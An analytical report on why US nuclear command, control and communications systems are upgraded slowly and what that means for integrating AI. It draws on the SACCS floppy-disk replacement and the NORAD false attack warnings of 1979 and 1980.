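# Slow upgrades of nuclear command, control and communications as a limit on AI integration

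## What nuclear command systems do and how they are replaced

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, computers, radios and procedures a government uses to learn of an attack, decide how to respond and direct its nuclear forces. In the United States it connects the president with bombers, submarines and missiles in underground silos. Much of the equipment is old. The Air Force used 8-inch floppy disks in one network for launch messages until June 2019, and the current replacement programme runs into the late 2030s.

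Artificial intelligence, meaning systems that learn from data, changes from month to month. Even if the Pentagon takes fifteen years to replace a radio, AI could raise or lower nuclear risk sooner than that. Whether it does depends partly on why replacement is slow, since some causes of delay would hold up new software as much as a new aircraft, and others would not. It also depends on whether AI has to enter the command system to affect nuclear risk.

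### From a warning to an order

Suppose another country fires a long-range missile at the United States. The flight takes less than thirty minutes. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes how the missile would be detected and tracked. Infrared satellites pick up the rocket's heat within minutes of lift-off, while the engine is still burning. Then, as the missile coasts through space, large ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain follow its path.

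Both streams of data go to the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment network. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the network is used to determine whether an attack on North America, US assets or US allies is under way. Its officers rely on dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles.

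If the warning holds up, duty officers connect the president with senior commanders and advisers in a secure conference. The main hub is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The officers describe what the sensors show and which responses the existing war plans offer. Only the president can order a launch, and US policy is that a person takes every action critical to informing and carrying out that decision. If the president chooses to strike, a command centre puts the order into a short coded message, called an emergency action message. Command posts send it to the forces over several routes, including land lines, satellites and relay aircraft. Crews in silos, bombers and submarines check it against codes they already hold before acting on it.

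The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) divides the work of nuclear command, control and communications into five functions. The first is detecting, warning of and characterising an attack, which is done by satellites, radars and the people who interpret their data. The second, adaptive planning, is writing and revising strike options as circumstances change. The third, conferencing, is the call between the president and advisers. The fourth is receiving and executing the president's orders, which involves the coded message and the crews who act on it. The fifth is managing and directing the forces, which goes on every day, even when there is no attack. Every administration since 1994 has published a nuclear policy statement of this kind, but a successor to the 2022 document had still not appeared in August 2026, when the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the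 Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) looked ahead to it.

Cortino and Murphy list five slightly different functions, taken from a 2020 Pentagon handbook, and expect the boundaries between them to blur in a crisis, when the same people must reconcile conflicting reports and decide quickly. The distinctions are more useful outside a crisis, because the functions depend on old hardware to very different degrees. A planner revising strike options works mostly with data and software, while a submarine crew waiting for a message depends on an antenna, a receiver and an aircraft that trails a long wire. The 2022 review included "advanced decision support technology" among the improvements the Pentagon wanted in the next generation of NC3. Decision support is software that sorts, summarises or recommends while a person decides, and it is the most obvious place to use AI.

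### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president validly orders their use, which is called positive control. They must never work otherwise, whether through an accident, a theft, a forged message or a crew acting on its own, which is called negative control. Every part of NC3 has to serve both demands, which are in tension.

Engineers get positive control through redundancy, by adding transmitters, relay aircraft and people able to pass an order along. They get negative control from obstacles, such as locks that open only with a code, rules that two people must act together, and checks that reject a message with a single wrong character. Adding routes for valid orders also adds routes for false ones, while adding obstacles creates more things that can fail when a valid order is sent.

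Positive control is easier to measure than negative control. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a June 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces. In the instruction, STRATCOM's staff treat NC3 as something to test like any other weapon system, with a reliability figure for the command and control procedures.

Negative control is hard to demonstrate that way, because the event to rule out is so rare. A tester who sends *n* messages through a new device and sees no false output can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under one in a million takes roughly three million clean trials, and a change to the device can mean starting again. A safety case therefore has to rely on analysis of the design, in which engineers trace what each part can do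 and look for any path from a fault to an unauthorised launch.

This cause of delay would apply fully to AI. An analyst can read a fixed rule and work out what it will do with a given input, but can't do the same by reading a model's billions of learned parameters.

### How big the system is

Counts of the systems that make up NC3 vary widely. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, spread across the military services, the commands and other parts of the Department of Defense. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2017), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts 62 component systems.

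Most of the gap seems to come from scope, since GAO was describing only the systems the Air Force had grouped as its "NC3 Weapon System". But GAO also put the Air Force's share at about 70 per cent of the department's NC3 systems. If that were a share of the number of systems, 62 would imply a total of around 90, far below 250, so scope can't explain the whole gap. The two counts presumably also differ in what they treat as one system. For example, a chain of radars could be a single entry or half a dozen.

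The boundaries of NC3 are also unclear. GAO noted that most NC3 systems serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, and some of the warning radars are also used for missile defence. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. The Mitchell Institute (2021), a think tank that argues for faster modernisation, said little has been written about the architecture because it is so highly classified. Hayes could analyse the STRATCOM instruction only because the Nautilus Institute, which published his work, had obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act.

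Cortino and Murphy describe a patchwork built piece by piece, without an overall design. A line of Arctic radars to detect Soviet bombers came in 1957, radars to detect missiles in 1961, and warning satellites in the 1970s. The last significant upgrade was in the 1980s, under President Reagan. After the Cold War, the government turned its attention to counterterrorism and put off replacing the systems. In 2026, General Davis of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, told the Senate that the Minuteman III missile had been on alert for 55 years.

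Hundreds of NC3 items have their own schedules, so the United States has no single date for upgrading the whole system. Anyone who claims that AI must wait for the upgrade has to specify which item they mean.

### The steps of an upgrade

An upgrade cycle is the time from a stated need to replace a system until the replacement is in use across the force. It includes setting a requirement, requesting a budget, awarding a contract, development, testing, nuclear certification and installation. These steps overlap, and the causes of delay change along the way.

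**Requirement.** Someone has to write down what the new system must do. For a satellite terminal on a bomber, the command that flies the aircraft, the service that operates the satellites and STRATCOM, which has to get its orders through, must all agree. This divided ownership lengthens the negotiation, as does a shortage of people for long-term planning. GAO found in 2017 that the Air Force had gained an understanding of the short-term needs of its 62 systems but had not had the resources to focus on their long-term needs. Since the threats and weaknesses that drive a requirement are mostly classified, few outsiders can point out that it is late or wrong.

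**Budget request.** NC3 is funded through an annual process. The Pentagon sent Congress its request for fiscal year 2025 in March 2024, for a year that began in October, so a need that surfaces just after a request goes in will usually wait more than a year for funding. It then competes for money with the weapons that NC3 serves. The Air Force is rebuilding its missiles, aircraft and nuclear command architecture all at once, as Gebara (2026) explained to a House committee. In *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), the Congressional Budget Office expects nuclear programmes' share of the Pentagon's acquisition money to rise from 10.1 per cent in 2025 to 13.2 per cent in 2031.

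Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Nuclear Control Modernization Deficiencies Remain* covered a June 2015 audit in which GAO reported that the Pentagon had delayed key satellite terminals for strategic bombers by several years. Later increments of other NC3 programmes were not yet funded.

**Contract.** Small fleets matter most at this stage. The Air Force has four E-4B airborne command posts and 76 B-52 bombers, so manufacturers cannot spread the cost of a special terminal over thousands of sales. Only a few firms have the cleared staff to bid. Officials who are short of time sometimes try to make it up when contracting. Of the eight NC3 programmes GAO examined in 2017, two planned to enter development without a systems engineering review, which checks whether requirements are feasible and affordable before the government signs a development contract. GAO judged four programmes' schedules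 so compressed that any problem in development, production or installation could delay them. Programme officials replied that they would revisit the acquisition strategies before finalising them.

**Development.** A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can drive damaging currents through wiring and electronics over a huge area. Radiation upsets microchips, and the disturbed upper atmosphere can block or scramble satellite signals. NC3 has to work despite these effects, during and after an attack. Designers therefore use hardened components, which tend to lag well behind commercial ones, and build shielding around them.

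Hardening also partly limits the use of AI. The processors that run large models are far from radiation-hardened, so these models are unlikely to run aboard survivable aircraft or satellites. But hardening does not prevent the same models from running in an ordinary computer centre that feeds analysis to a headquarters in peacetime or in the early hours of a crisis.

**Testing.** The United States has observed a moratorium on nuclear explosive tests since 1992, so engineers check nuclear hardness with simulators and calculation. Other tests need the real platform, which may not be available. *Poor B-52 Readiness Creating Testing Challenges For New AGM-181A Nuclear Cruise Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) reports GAO's finding that low availability of older aircraft had created hurdles for the missile's flight tests. Testing a new bomber radio is a smaller job, but it has to wait for time on the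 same aircraft.

**Nuclear certification** is the formal finding that a component meets nuclear safety, security and reliability rules, and no one may use the component in nuclear operations without it. The U.S. Air Force's certification programme covers procedures, software, personnel, equipment, facilities and whole organisations, according to one of its design standards. Under an appendix, *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF) Appendix B*, the plan for a single component identifies the safety analysis, design approval report and interface drawings that evaluators will need, and includes a draft schedule of milestones. It may also include a matrix that matches each safety requirement to the part of the equipment it applies to. The service keeps certified items on a master list governed by the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI 63-125* (2020) and tracks submissions with a dedicated software tool.

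Software has to be verified by a team independent of the people who wrote it. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force’s Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) looked at three aircraft that were to carry the B61-12 bomb, and found that the F-35 programme office had struggled to interpret how independent that team had to be from the office itself and from the main contractor. This is an aircraft case, and public documents leave it unclear how far the full certification process reaches beyond the weapons and their launchers into the wider NC3 network. Still, if experienced officials had difficulty agreeing who may check conventional code, a learned model will raise harder questions, starting with what it would mean to check one. GAO's *Oversight of the DOD Nuclear Enterprise* (2023) listed as still open a recommendation that the Air Force collect and share what it learns from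 certification problems, and another to put a named official or organisation in charge of monitoring those problems.

**Installation.** NC3 must operate continuously, so crews run the old and new systems side by side during a replacement. In 2025, Air Force officials told GAO that replacing the Minuteman III meant operating two weapon systems at once while converting one into the other. In 2026, GAO again pointed to the burden of doing this while meeting round-the-clock duty. CBO estimates that mixed fleets of old and new weapons will last a decade or more after the first deployments.

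Aircraft get new equipment mostly during depot overhauls, which a B-52 has about every four years. Even a finished, certified radio therefore needs about four years to reach the whole fleet, unless the Air Force pulls bombers off duty early. The depot has other work too. The B-52 entered service in 1955 with a projected life of twenty years and is now due to fly until 2050, with an estimated $21 billion of modernisation that includes engines and radar as well as communications. GAO warned in July 2026 that the maintenance plans left no room for further delay to the engines.

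Fielding the terminals, the last step in replacing a satellite communications system, can lag behind launching the satellites. The first Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellite, built to carry messages through a nuclear war, was launched in August 2010. In February 2024, more than thirteen years later, the head of STRATCOM, General Anthony Cotton, testified that the constellation was complete and that the command post terminals that use it were "nearing fully-fielded status". By then the Space Force was developing the successor satellites.

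Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reported in July that the average time to deliver a capability had risen this year across the wider set of weapons programmes GAO follows.

Some changes go through a shorter process. In a technology refresh, engineers replace ageing parts but keep the design and function, so they avoid the debate over requirements. The Congressional Research Service also says that the warning radars, and the network that combines their data with the satellites' data, are periodically upgraded. One of these upgrades could add new processing software long before anyone replaces the radar.

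### What it costs

CBO expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on command, control, communications and early-warning systems from 2025 to 2034. Of that, $78 billion is for early warning, $41 billion for communications and $35 billion for command and control. About half, $79 billion, is for modernisation, and the rest is for running existing and future systems.

CBO's estimates for the same category have grown quickly. *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2014 to 2023* (2013) put it at $56 billion, and CBO's 2017 estimate was $58 billion for 2017 to 2026. Between the 2023 and 2025 estimates it rose by $37 billion, or 32 per cent. Some of this increase comes from inflation and from the shifting ten-year window, which drops early years of planning and adds later years of production. The largest new item CBO mentions is a Space Force plan to greatly expand the number of missile-warning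 and tracking satellites.

High spending does not mean the upgrades will be fast. The $154 billion estimate assumes that every programme runs on time and on budget. CBO adds an allowance for typical cost overruns, but only for nuclear forces as a whole. If NC3 overran at the same average rate as the rest of the Pentagon's nuclear budget, about 14 per cent, it would cost about $21 billion more, and such overruns tend to come with delays.

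### Who is in charge

For most of its history, NC3 was divided among many owners, with no one in charge of the whole. Reviews that the Pentagon ordered in 2014, after incidents involving its nuclear forces and their leaders, concluded that no single entity governed the "loose federation" of nuclear activities. A 2015 review of NC3 alone found that responsibility, accountability and authority were diffused, and that the Pentagon had poorly managed how it bought and sustained some systems. It made 13 recommendations.

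In 2018 Jim Mattis, then Secretary of Defense, made the commander of STRATCOM the single operational commander for NC3. Members of Congress wrote that they expected clearer lines of authority as a result. Cortino and Murphy credit the change with partly easing the problem, and GAO's later reports support the view that the improvement was only partial.

A few months after the decision, in November 2018, GAO recommended in *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* that the Pentagon define more clearly the roles of its nuclear oversight bodies and how they should work together. A 2021 GAO report of the same name found that five of the 13 recommendations from 2015 were still open, although officials had proposed closing four of them. By then the Pentagon had replaced its main oversight group, again without defining the new group's roles. It replaced that group too in 2022. In October 2023 GAO's recommendation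 that the department update its guidance on who oversees NC3 was still open, and GAO warned that so many reorganisations put continuity at risk.

Congress passed a law for fiscal year 2024 that gathered NC3 into one budget category across the services and required a yearly assessment of what the department spends on sustaining and modernising it. This makes neglected equipment easier to spot. STRATCOM can state what it needs, but it still relies on the Air Force, the Navy and the Space Force to buy and install most of it. Software that STRATCOM's staff use at their own headquarters needs fewer approvals from the services.

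## The floppy disks in the Strategic Automated Command and Control System

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, or SACCS, is an Air Force network that carries messages from command centres to bomber and missile units. Its main job is to send and receive emergency action messages. It became famous for its 8-inch floppy disks. GAO and the Air Force published target dates for replacing the disks and for replacing the whole system, so readers can see how far each upgrade slipped.

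### The network and its computers

Launch orders are only part of the traffic on SACCS. The U.S. Air Force's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2019), a budget justification written for Congress, also lists messages directing the forces, status reports from units, and general information from STRATCOM. The network is small, with 175 users and $5.6 million in funding for fiscal year 2016, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016), a survey of old computers across the government.

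The Air Force describes SACCS as its primary "non-survivable" system for passing these messages, meaning that planners don't count on it after a nuclear attack. Staff can use it every day and in the minutes before warheads land, but afterward they would have to rely on routes built to survive, such as relay aircraft.

The network runs on IBM Series/1 computers, which came out in 1976, according to International Business Times. The programs are written in assembly language, which typically works on only one make of computer, so the Air Force can't simply copy them onto a newer machine. Each 8-inch disk held 80 kilobytes. GAO calculated that a single modern flash drive could hold the contents of more than 3.2 million of them, or 256 gigabytes.

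### Replacing the disks

In 2014 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* drew public attention to the disks, although Gallagher (2019) noted that many people in the defence community already knew about them. Two years later GAO reported that the Pentagon was working on two upgrades. The first would replace the floppy disks with secure digital cards by the end of September 2017, by which time officials also expected to update the terminals and some communications processors. The second, a $60 million replacement of the entire system, was due in fiscal year 2020. GAO's profile of SACCS nevertheless gave an expected end date of 2030, perhaps because the Pentagon counted the replacement as part of the same investment.

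Pentagon spokeswoman Valerie Henderson said at the time, "This system remains in use because, in short, it still works."

The disks stayed in use until June 2019, 21 months past the target. Hardly anyone outside the Air Force noticed the change until October, when Insinna's *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* quoted Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, who commanded the squadron that maintains SACCS at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Rossi described the new storage only as a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution", so it's unclear whether the Air Force used the cards it had planned on.

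The Series/1 computers stayed, and PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks* noted that they seemed likely to be around for a while. The network also kept its function, and a Global Strike Command spokesman confirmed in a news report excerpted by beSpacific that SACCS was still in use. Rossi would say only that the Air Force had made some recent improvements to speed or connectivity. Insinna could not establish whether the new terminals due in 2017 had arrived.

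The software, by contrast, changes all the time, as young Air Force programmers at Offutt rewrite old code to make it easier to maintain. Most of them work on the programs and screens that missile crews and other users see. The software in SACCS therefore changed continuously, while a storage device took several years to change and the computers took much longer.

### How old the computers are

Several press accounts from October 2019 overstated the age of the computers. Comeau (2019) wrote that the Air Force had installed the Series/1 machines more than 50 years earlier, and Gallagher dated their installation to the 1960s and 1970s. Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye* put the use of 8-inch disks at more than 50 years. But GAO dates the 8-inch disk to the 1970s, and IBM did not release the Series/1 until 1976, so the computers were at most 43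 years old when the disks were retired. None of these accounts gives a reliable year of installation.

The mistake probably comes from confusing the system's age with the age of its parts. GAO reported that SACCS was 53 years old, counting from 1963, but noted that individual components could be newer. According to Task & Purpose, SACCS became fully operational in January 1968. If that's right, the network ran on earlier computers for at least eight years, and the Air Force has already replaced the machines once while keeping the system.

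### The full replacement

The Air Force called the new system SACCS-R. It planned to replace all the network's components with a message system the Navy already had, and to remove the central message processor at Offutt. The schedule slipped, even though reusing an existing design should have saved time. The U.S. Air Force's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2018) gave a later schedule than the one GAO had reported, and the next year's edition gave a later one still.

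| Step | Date in the February 2018 plan | Date in the February 2019 plan | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review | September 2017 | May 2019 | 20 months |
| Approval to begin engineering development | February 2018 | June 2019 | 16 months |
| Critical design review | March 2019 | June 2020 | 15 months |
| Approval to begin production | October 2020 | June 2022 | 20 months |
| Full operation | January to March 2022 | July to September 2023 | 18 months |

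The 2018 plan dated the preliminary design review to a month that had already passed, but a year later the review had still not taken place. Over the same 12 months, the planned date for full operation slipped by 18 months. The replacement was expected within four and a half years in March 2016, in about four years in February 2018, and in about four and a half years in February 2019.

In March 2024, when the Air Force sent Congress its budget request for fiscal year 2025, the project was still in the phase of maturing technology and reducing risk, according to HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a commercial summary of the request. The 2018 schedule had that phase ending in 2017. The Air Force had also linked the work to Sentinel, the missile meant to replace the Minuteman III, so delays to the missile could now delay the message network.

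Money has not been the obvious obstacle. According to HigherGov, the Air Force spent about $125 million from 2016 to 2023 on research and development under the budget line that pays for SACCS, about twice the $60 million GAO had reported for the entire replacement. The comparison is rough because the line also covers other NC3 work, including nearly $15 million for studies of the wider NC3 architecture in 2018 and 2019.

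In April 2026 the Department of the Air Force's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) listed $13.4 million for the line in fiscal year 2026 and a request of $44.4 million for 2027. Two years earlier the Air Force had expected to need only $14.5 million for 2027. The budget tables contain no explanation for the increase, which could reflect a final push or a new problem, and some of the money may be for other systems. But the request is the largest for research and development in the line's published history, which doesn't suggest that SACCS-R is finished, six years after the date GAO reported.

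### Whether the old system was safer

Rossi called SACCS "old" and "very good". The case for keeping it was that it worked, technicians could repair it, and hackers could not reach it.

When a circuit board fails in newer electronics, technicians usually replace it. At Offutt, civilian specialists repair the board itself, sometimes spending hours at a microscope to replace a copper wire. Rossi said some of his staff could tell what had gone wrong from a fault code alone. Repairing boards gives the squadron some independence from suppliers, but only as long as spare parts and skilled people last. The Air Force hired civilians for the work because airmen would have needed years of training to match them.

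Eight months before Rossi's interview, the U.S. Air Force told Congress that some SACCS equipment was "no longer repairable" because manufacturers had stopped making the parts. It warned that the system might stop working once the remaining spares ran out. Both accounts may be true, but of different components. Officials asking for money also have a reason to stress the equipment's problems, while an officer speaking to a reporter about a nuclear system has a reason to reassure.

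Rossi argued that SACCS was secure because "you can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address identifies a computer on any network that uses the Internet Protocol, including the internet. The Washington Times (2019) turned this into a stronger claim, that people considered SACCS unhackable because it predated the internet. But age has little to do with security, since an old computer connected to the internet can be very easy to break into.

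Isolation protects SACCS, as does unfamiliarity to a lesser extent. An attacker in another country can't find the network by scanning the internet or break in from a home computer with a stolen password. Common malware won't run on a Series/1, and anyone who wanted to attack one would have to learn an obsolete machine and its assembly language, with few chances to practise. These protections rule out most of the attacks that trouble ordinary organisations.

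Isolation and specialised equipment offer much less protection against a government willing to spend years on an attack. Isolated computers still need new software, spare parts and maintenance, and each gives an attacker a way in. The programmers at Offutt write code that someone must load onto the system. If an attacker altered the code before then, or recruited one of the people who handle it, the lack of an IP address would make no difference. Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. It could spread on USB drives and targeted the particular industrial controllers at the plant.

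Isolation also doesn't protect the lines between sites, which an enemy could cut, or prevent mistakes by authorised users. If a command centre sent the wrong message, SACCS would deliver it as reliably as any other.

Someone who broke into the network would still need valid codes to forge a launch order. Blocking or delaying real messages would be easier and would weaken positive control. The damage would be limited as long as the same order reached the forces by other routes.

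The Air Force evidently didn't think isolation was enough. In its 2019 justification, it argued that the new equipment would reduce cybersecurity problems and was needed to secure the system against modern threats. GAO had noted of the government's old computers in general that once a vendor stops supporting a product, nobody supplies fixes for its weaknesses. But GAO's examples were Microsoft operating systems from the 1980s and 1990s, which attackers know far better than they know the Series/1.

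The replacement will lose some of the old system's protection. According to HigherGov, the Air Force is moving SACCS from time-division multiplexing, in which each connection gets fixed time slots on a shared line, to a network based on the Internet Protocol. Such a network can stay separate from the public internet, so an outsider may still have no direct way in. But its computers will have IP addresses, and an attacker who did get in would find familiar equipment and software, and AI tools may also be better at finding flaws in them. Much of the recent work on SACCS-R has gone into securing the new network, and the Air Force plans to set up teams to defend it.

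The old system is probably safer against a casual attacker, and the new one should be easier to monitor and repair. It's hard to tell from public information which is safer against Russia or China, because that depends on how well the Air Force guards the code, the parts and the people, and almost all of that is secret.

### What the case shows for AI

SACCS could not run a modern AI model, either before or after the Air Force replaced its floppy disks. Even a language model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, would need about a gigabyte at one byte per parameter, or 12,500 of the old disks. The new storage may well be large enough to hold it, but a processor designed in the 1970s could not run it at any useful speed. The technology refresh took more than three years, counting from March 2016, when officials told GAO that the plan was under way, and it did not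 make the system capable of running such models.

The full replacement would remove at least part of the hardware barrier, but it would not bring in AI by itself. The Air Force's plans for SACCS-R list a core message processor, an adapter for existing equipment and software for the users' terminals. To add a learned model, someone would have to write a new requirement and get the result through nuclear certification.

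There is also little for an AI model to do in SACCS. The system exists to deliver short coded messages exactly as the sender wrote them, and software that might change a character would do more harm than good. The old hardware is keeping AI out of a system where few people would want it anyway, so the floppy disks are weaker evidence about AI and nuclear risk than they first appear.

AI could still affect SACCS sooner by helping programmers write its software. A programmer at Offutt could use a model on a separate computer to translate or rewrite old code, and the resulting program would run on the existing machines without a model. Testers could read it line by line, as they would any other program. How soon this happens depends on the squadron's rules for its programmers. The 2019 interviews suggest that the squadron was already rewriting code continuously.

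SACCS is also not representative of NC3 as a whole. Insinna described it as one of many old and duplicative systems for sending emergency action messages. The Air Force funds several other systems from the same budget line, including terminals for receiving the messages, a system for alerting aircrews and a secure telephone network. All of these pass on information or orders. A learned model would have more uses in the parts of NC3 that handle warning and planning.

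Those parts have different schedules and budgets from SACCS. For fiscal year 2027, the Air Force is requesting $44.4 million for the budget line that includes SACCS. The Department of the Air Force is requesting about 80 times as much, $3.6 billion, to develop missile-warning and tracking satellites in low orbit.

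## The false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980

Computers have sorted attack warnings since the 1950s, sometimes with serious errors. In November 1979 and June 1980, screens in US command posts showed Soviet missiles that did not exist. The warning system belonged to NORAD, then the North American Air Defense Command, which the United States and Canada run together. NORAD was replacing its computers at the time, so the episodes are evidence about upgrades as well as automation.

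### Early automation

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, counts two radar networks among the beginnings of the US nuclear command system. The Air Force started the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, in the early 1950s to detect Soviet bombers. Its computers combined reports from many radars, worked out each aircraft's path and helped controllers steer fighters towards it. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System tracked missiles in a similar way and gave about fifteen minutes' warning of an attack.

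Engineers wrote the rules for these systems by hand. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that nuclear operations have used rule-based automation for decades. It works well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones. In October 1960 the missile-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack, evidently because no rule covered such echoes. Officers soon realised the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on false warnings.

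### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a top-secret memo, which Odom, a White House military aide, forwarded with a cover note (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive later put the number at 1,400 ballistic missiles, which may include missiles from silos. NORAD's computers automatically sent the warning to other command posts, including the Pentagon and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which at the time controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

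The data came from a simulated attack, and Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell it was false. A senior officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, an emergency call among senior commanders that is one level below the call that includes the president. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

SAC and the Pentagon also had direct lines from the warning satellites and some of the radars. Within a minute, officers there had noticed that the sensor data didn't match the display. NORAD began to doubt the warning at about the same time, because the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no missiles coming from submarines. The conference concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack. *November 9, 1979*, a note on an Air Force history site, reports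 that eight minutes passed before NORAD made its own assessment.

Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that nobody had ordered a higher alert. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article for a US military website, adds that command centres notified the president. Brown's account is probably the most reliable. He had reasons to play the event down, but he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the event, to the president, whom the command centres had supposedly notified.

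The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter a few days later that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

### Testing on the live system

NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation got into the regular warning display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force's chief of staff after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The documents suggest a less simple cause than the popular explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake.

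NORAD began the 427M system in 1968 and expected initial operation in 1976. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) put the new date at November 1981, for a total of 155 months, compared with about 64 for a typical computer upgrade. Buying the machines took the usual 34 months, but converting the software took 69 months instead of 12, and testing was expected to take 26 instead of 6.

GAO blamed scattered management and unsuitable computers. Management was spread across eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times for the programme's managers to move nearer to Cheyenne Mountain, without success. In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force told NORAD to use the standard computers they had chosen for military commands worldwide. GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981) records NORAD's objection that these would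 not be adequate. The machines were not designed to process data in real time, and making the standard software do so took nearly a quarter of NORAD's software budget. NORAD also had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements.

If testing was to take 26 months and end in November 1981, it began in about September 1979, two months before the false attack. NORAD's staff were watching for real missiles on the same system that programmers were still testing. NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen the danger and recommended a separate computer for tests, but that the request had failed for lack of funds.

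After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million to build a test centre away from Cheyenne Mountain. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months came through in less than two, according to Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The centre began work in September 1980.

Brown had told Carter that new rules on connecting test computers had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases four months later. On 5 March 1980, during checks of a new radar on the West Coast, a computer identified a simulated missile as real. The next day, in a test involving 427M, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly and test data went out as genuine. No forces moved in response to either. The organisers of the 6 March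 test had warned everyone 72 hours ahead and kept an open voice line to the command posts, so people knew the data was not real.

### A failed chip

The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent chip in the device that assembled NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD constantly sent these posts filler messages to check its lines to them. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip began to fail, it replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so different posts received different numbers. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed nothing wrong, so the people responsible for judging the warning couldn't see it.

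*False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, lists the numbers. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, adds which posts saw nothing.

| Date | SAC, Nebraska | Pentagon | Alternate command post, Maryland | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none | 9,000 | 6 seconds |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then 220 | none | 33 minutes until SAC ended its alert |
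| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | 17 minutes until SAC ended its alert |

The only response on 28 May was to start a technical investigation. The alarm on 3 June began at about 2:26 in the morning, Washington time. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Even so, within two minutes of the first display, SAC's duty controller had ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Missiles from submarines could arrive so quickly that SAC's standard procedure was to move its crews before anyone had settled whether a warning was real. The screen then cleared and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. A few minutes later, 2,020 land-based missiles appeared on the screen.

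Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed missiles, first 200 from submarines and then 220 land-based ones, all of which had supposedly already landed. By this time every command post was convinced that the data was wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater say was meant to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the call triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack and stayed up for several hours. The president's emergency aircraft had already taxied into position and held there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, circulated two days later.

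NORAD then put its computers back into the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the response stopped short of a threat assessment conference this time. GAO lists 6 June among the dates of such conferences, apparently in error.

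The chip does not explain everything, since neither 9,000 nor 6 contains a 2. In July, Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Engineers from NORAD and its contractor, Ford Aerospace, still concluded that the chip was the cause.

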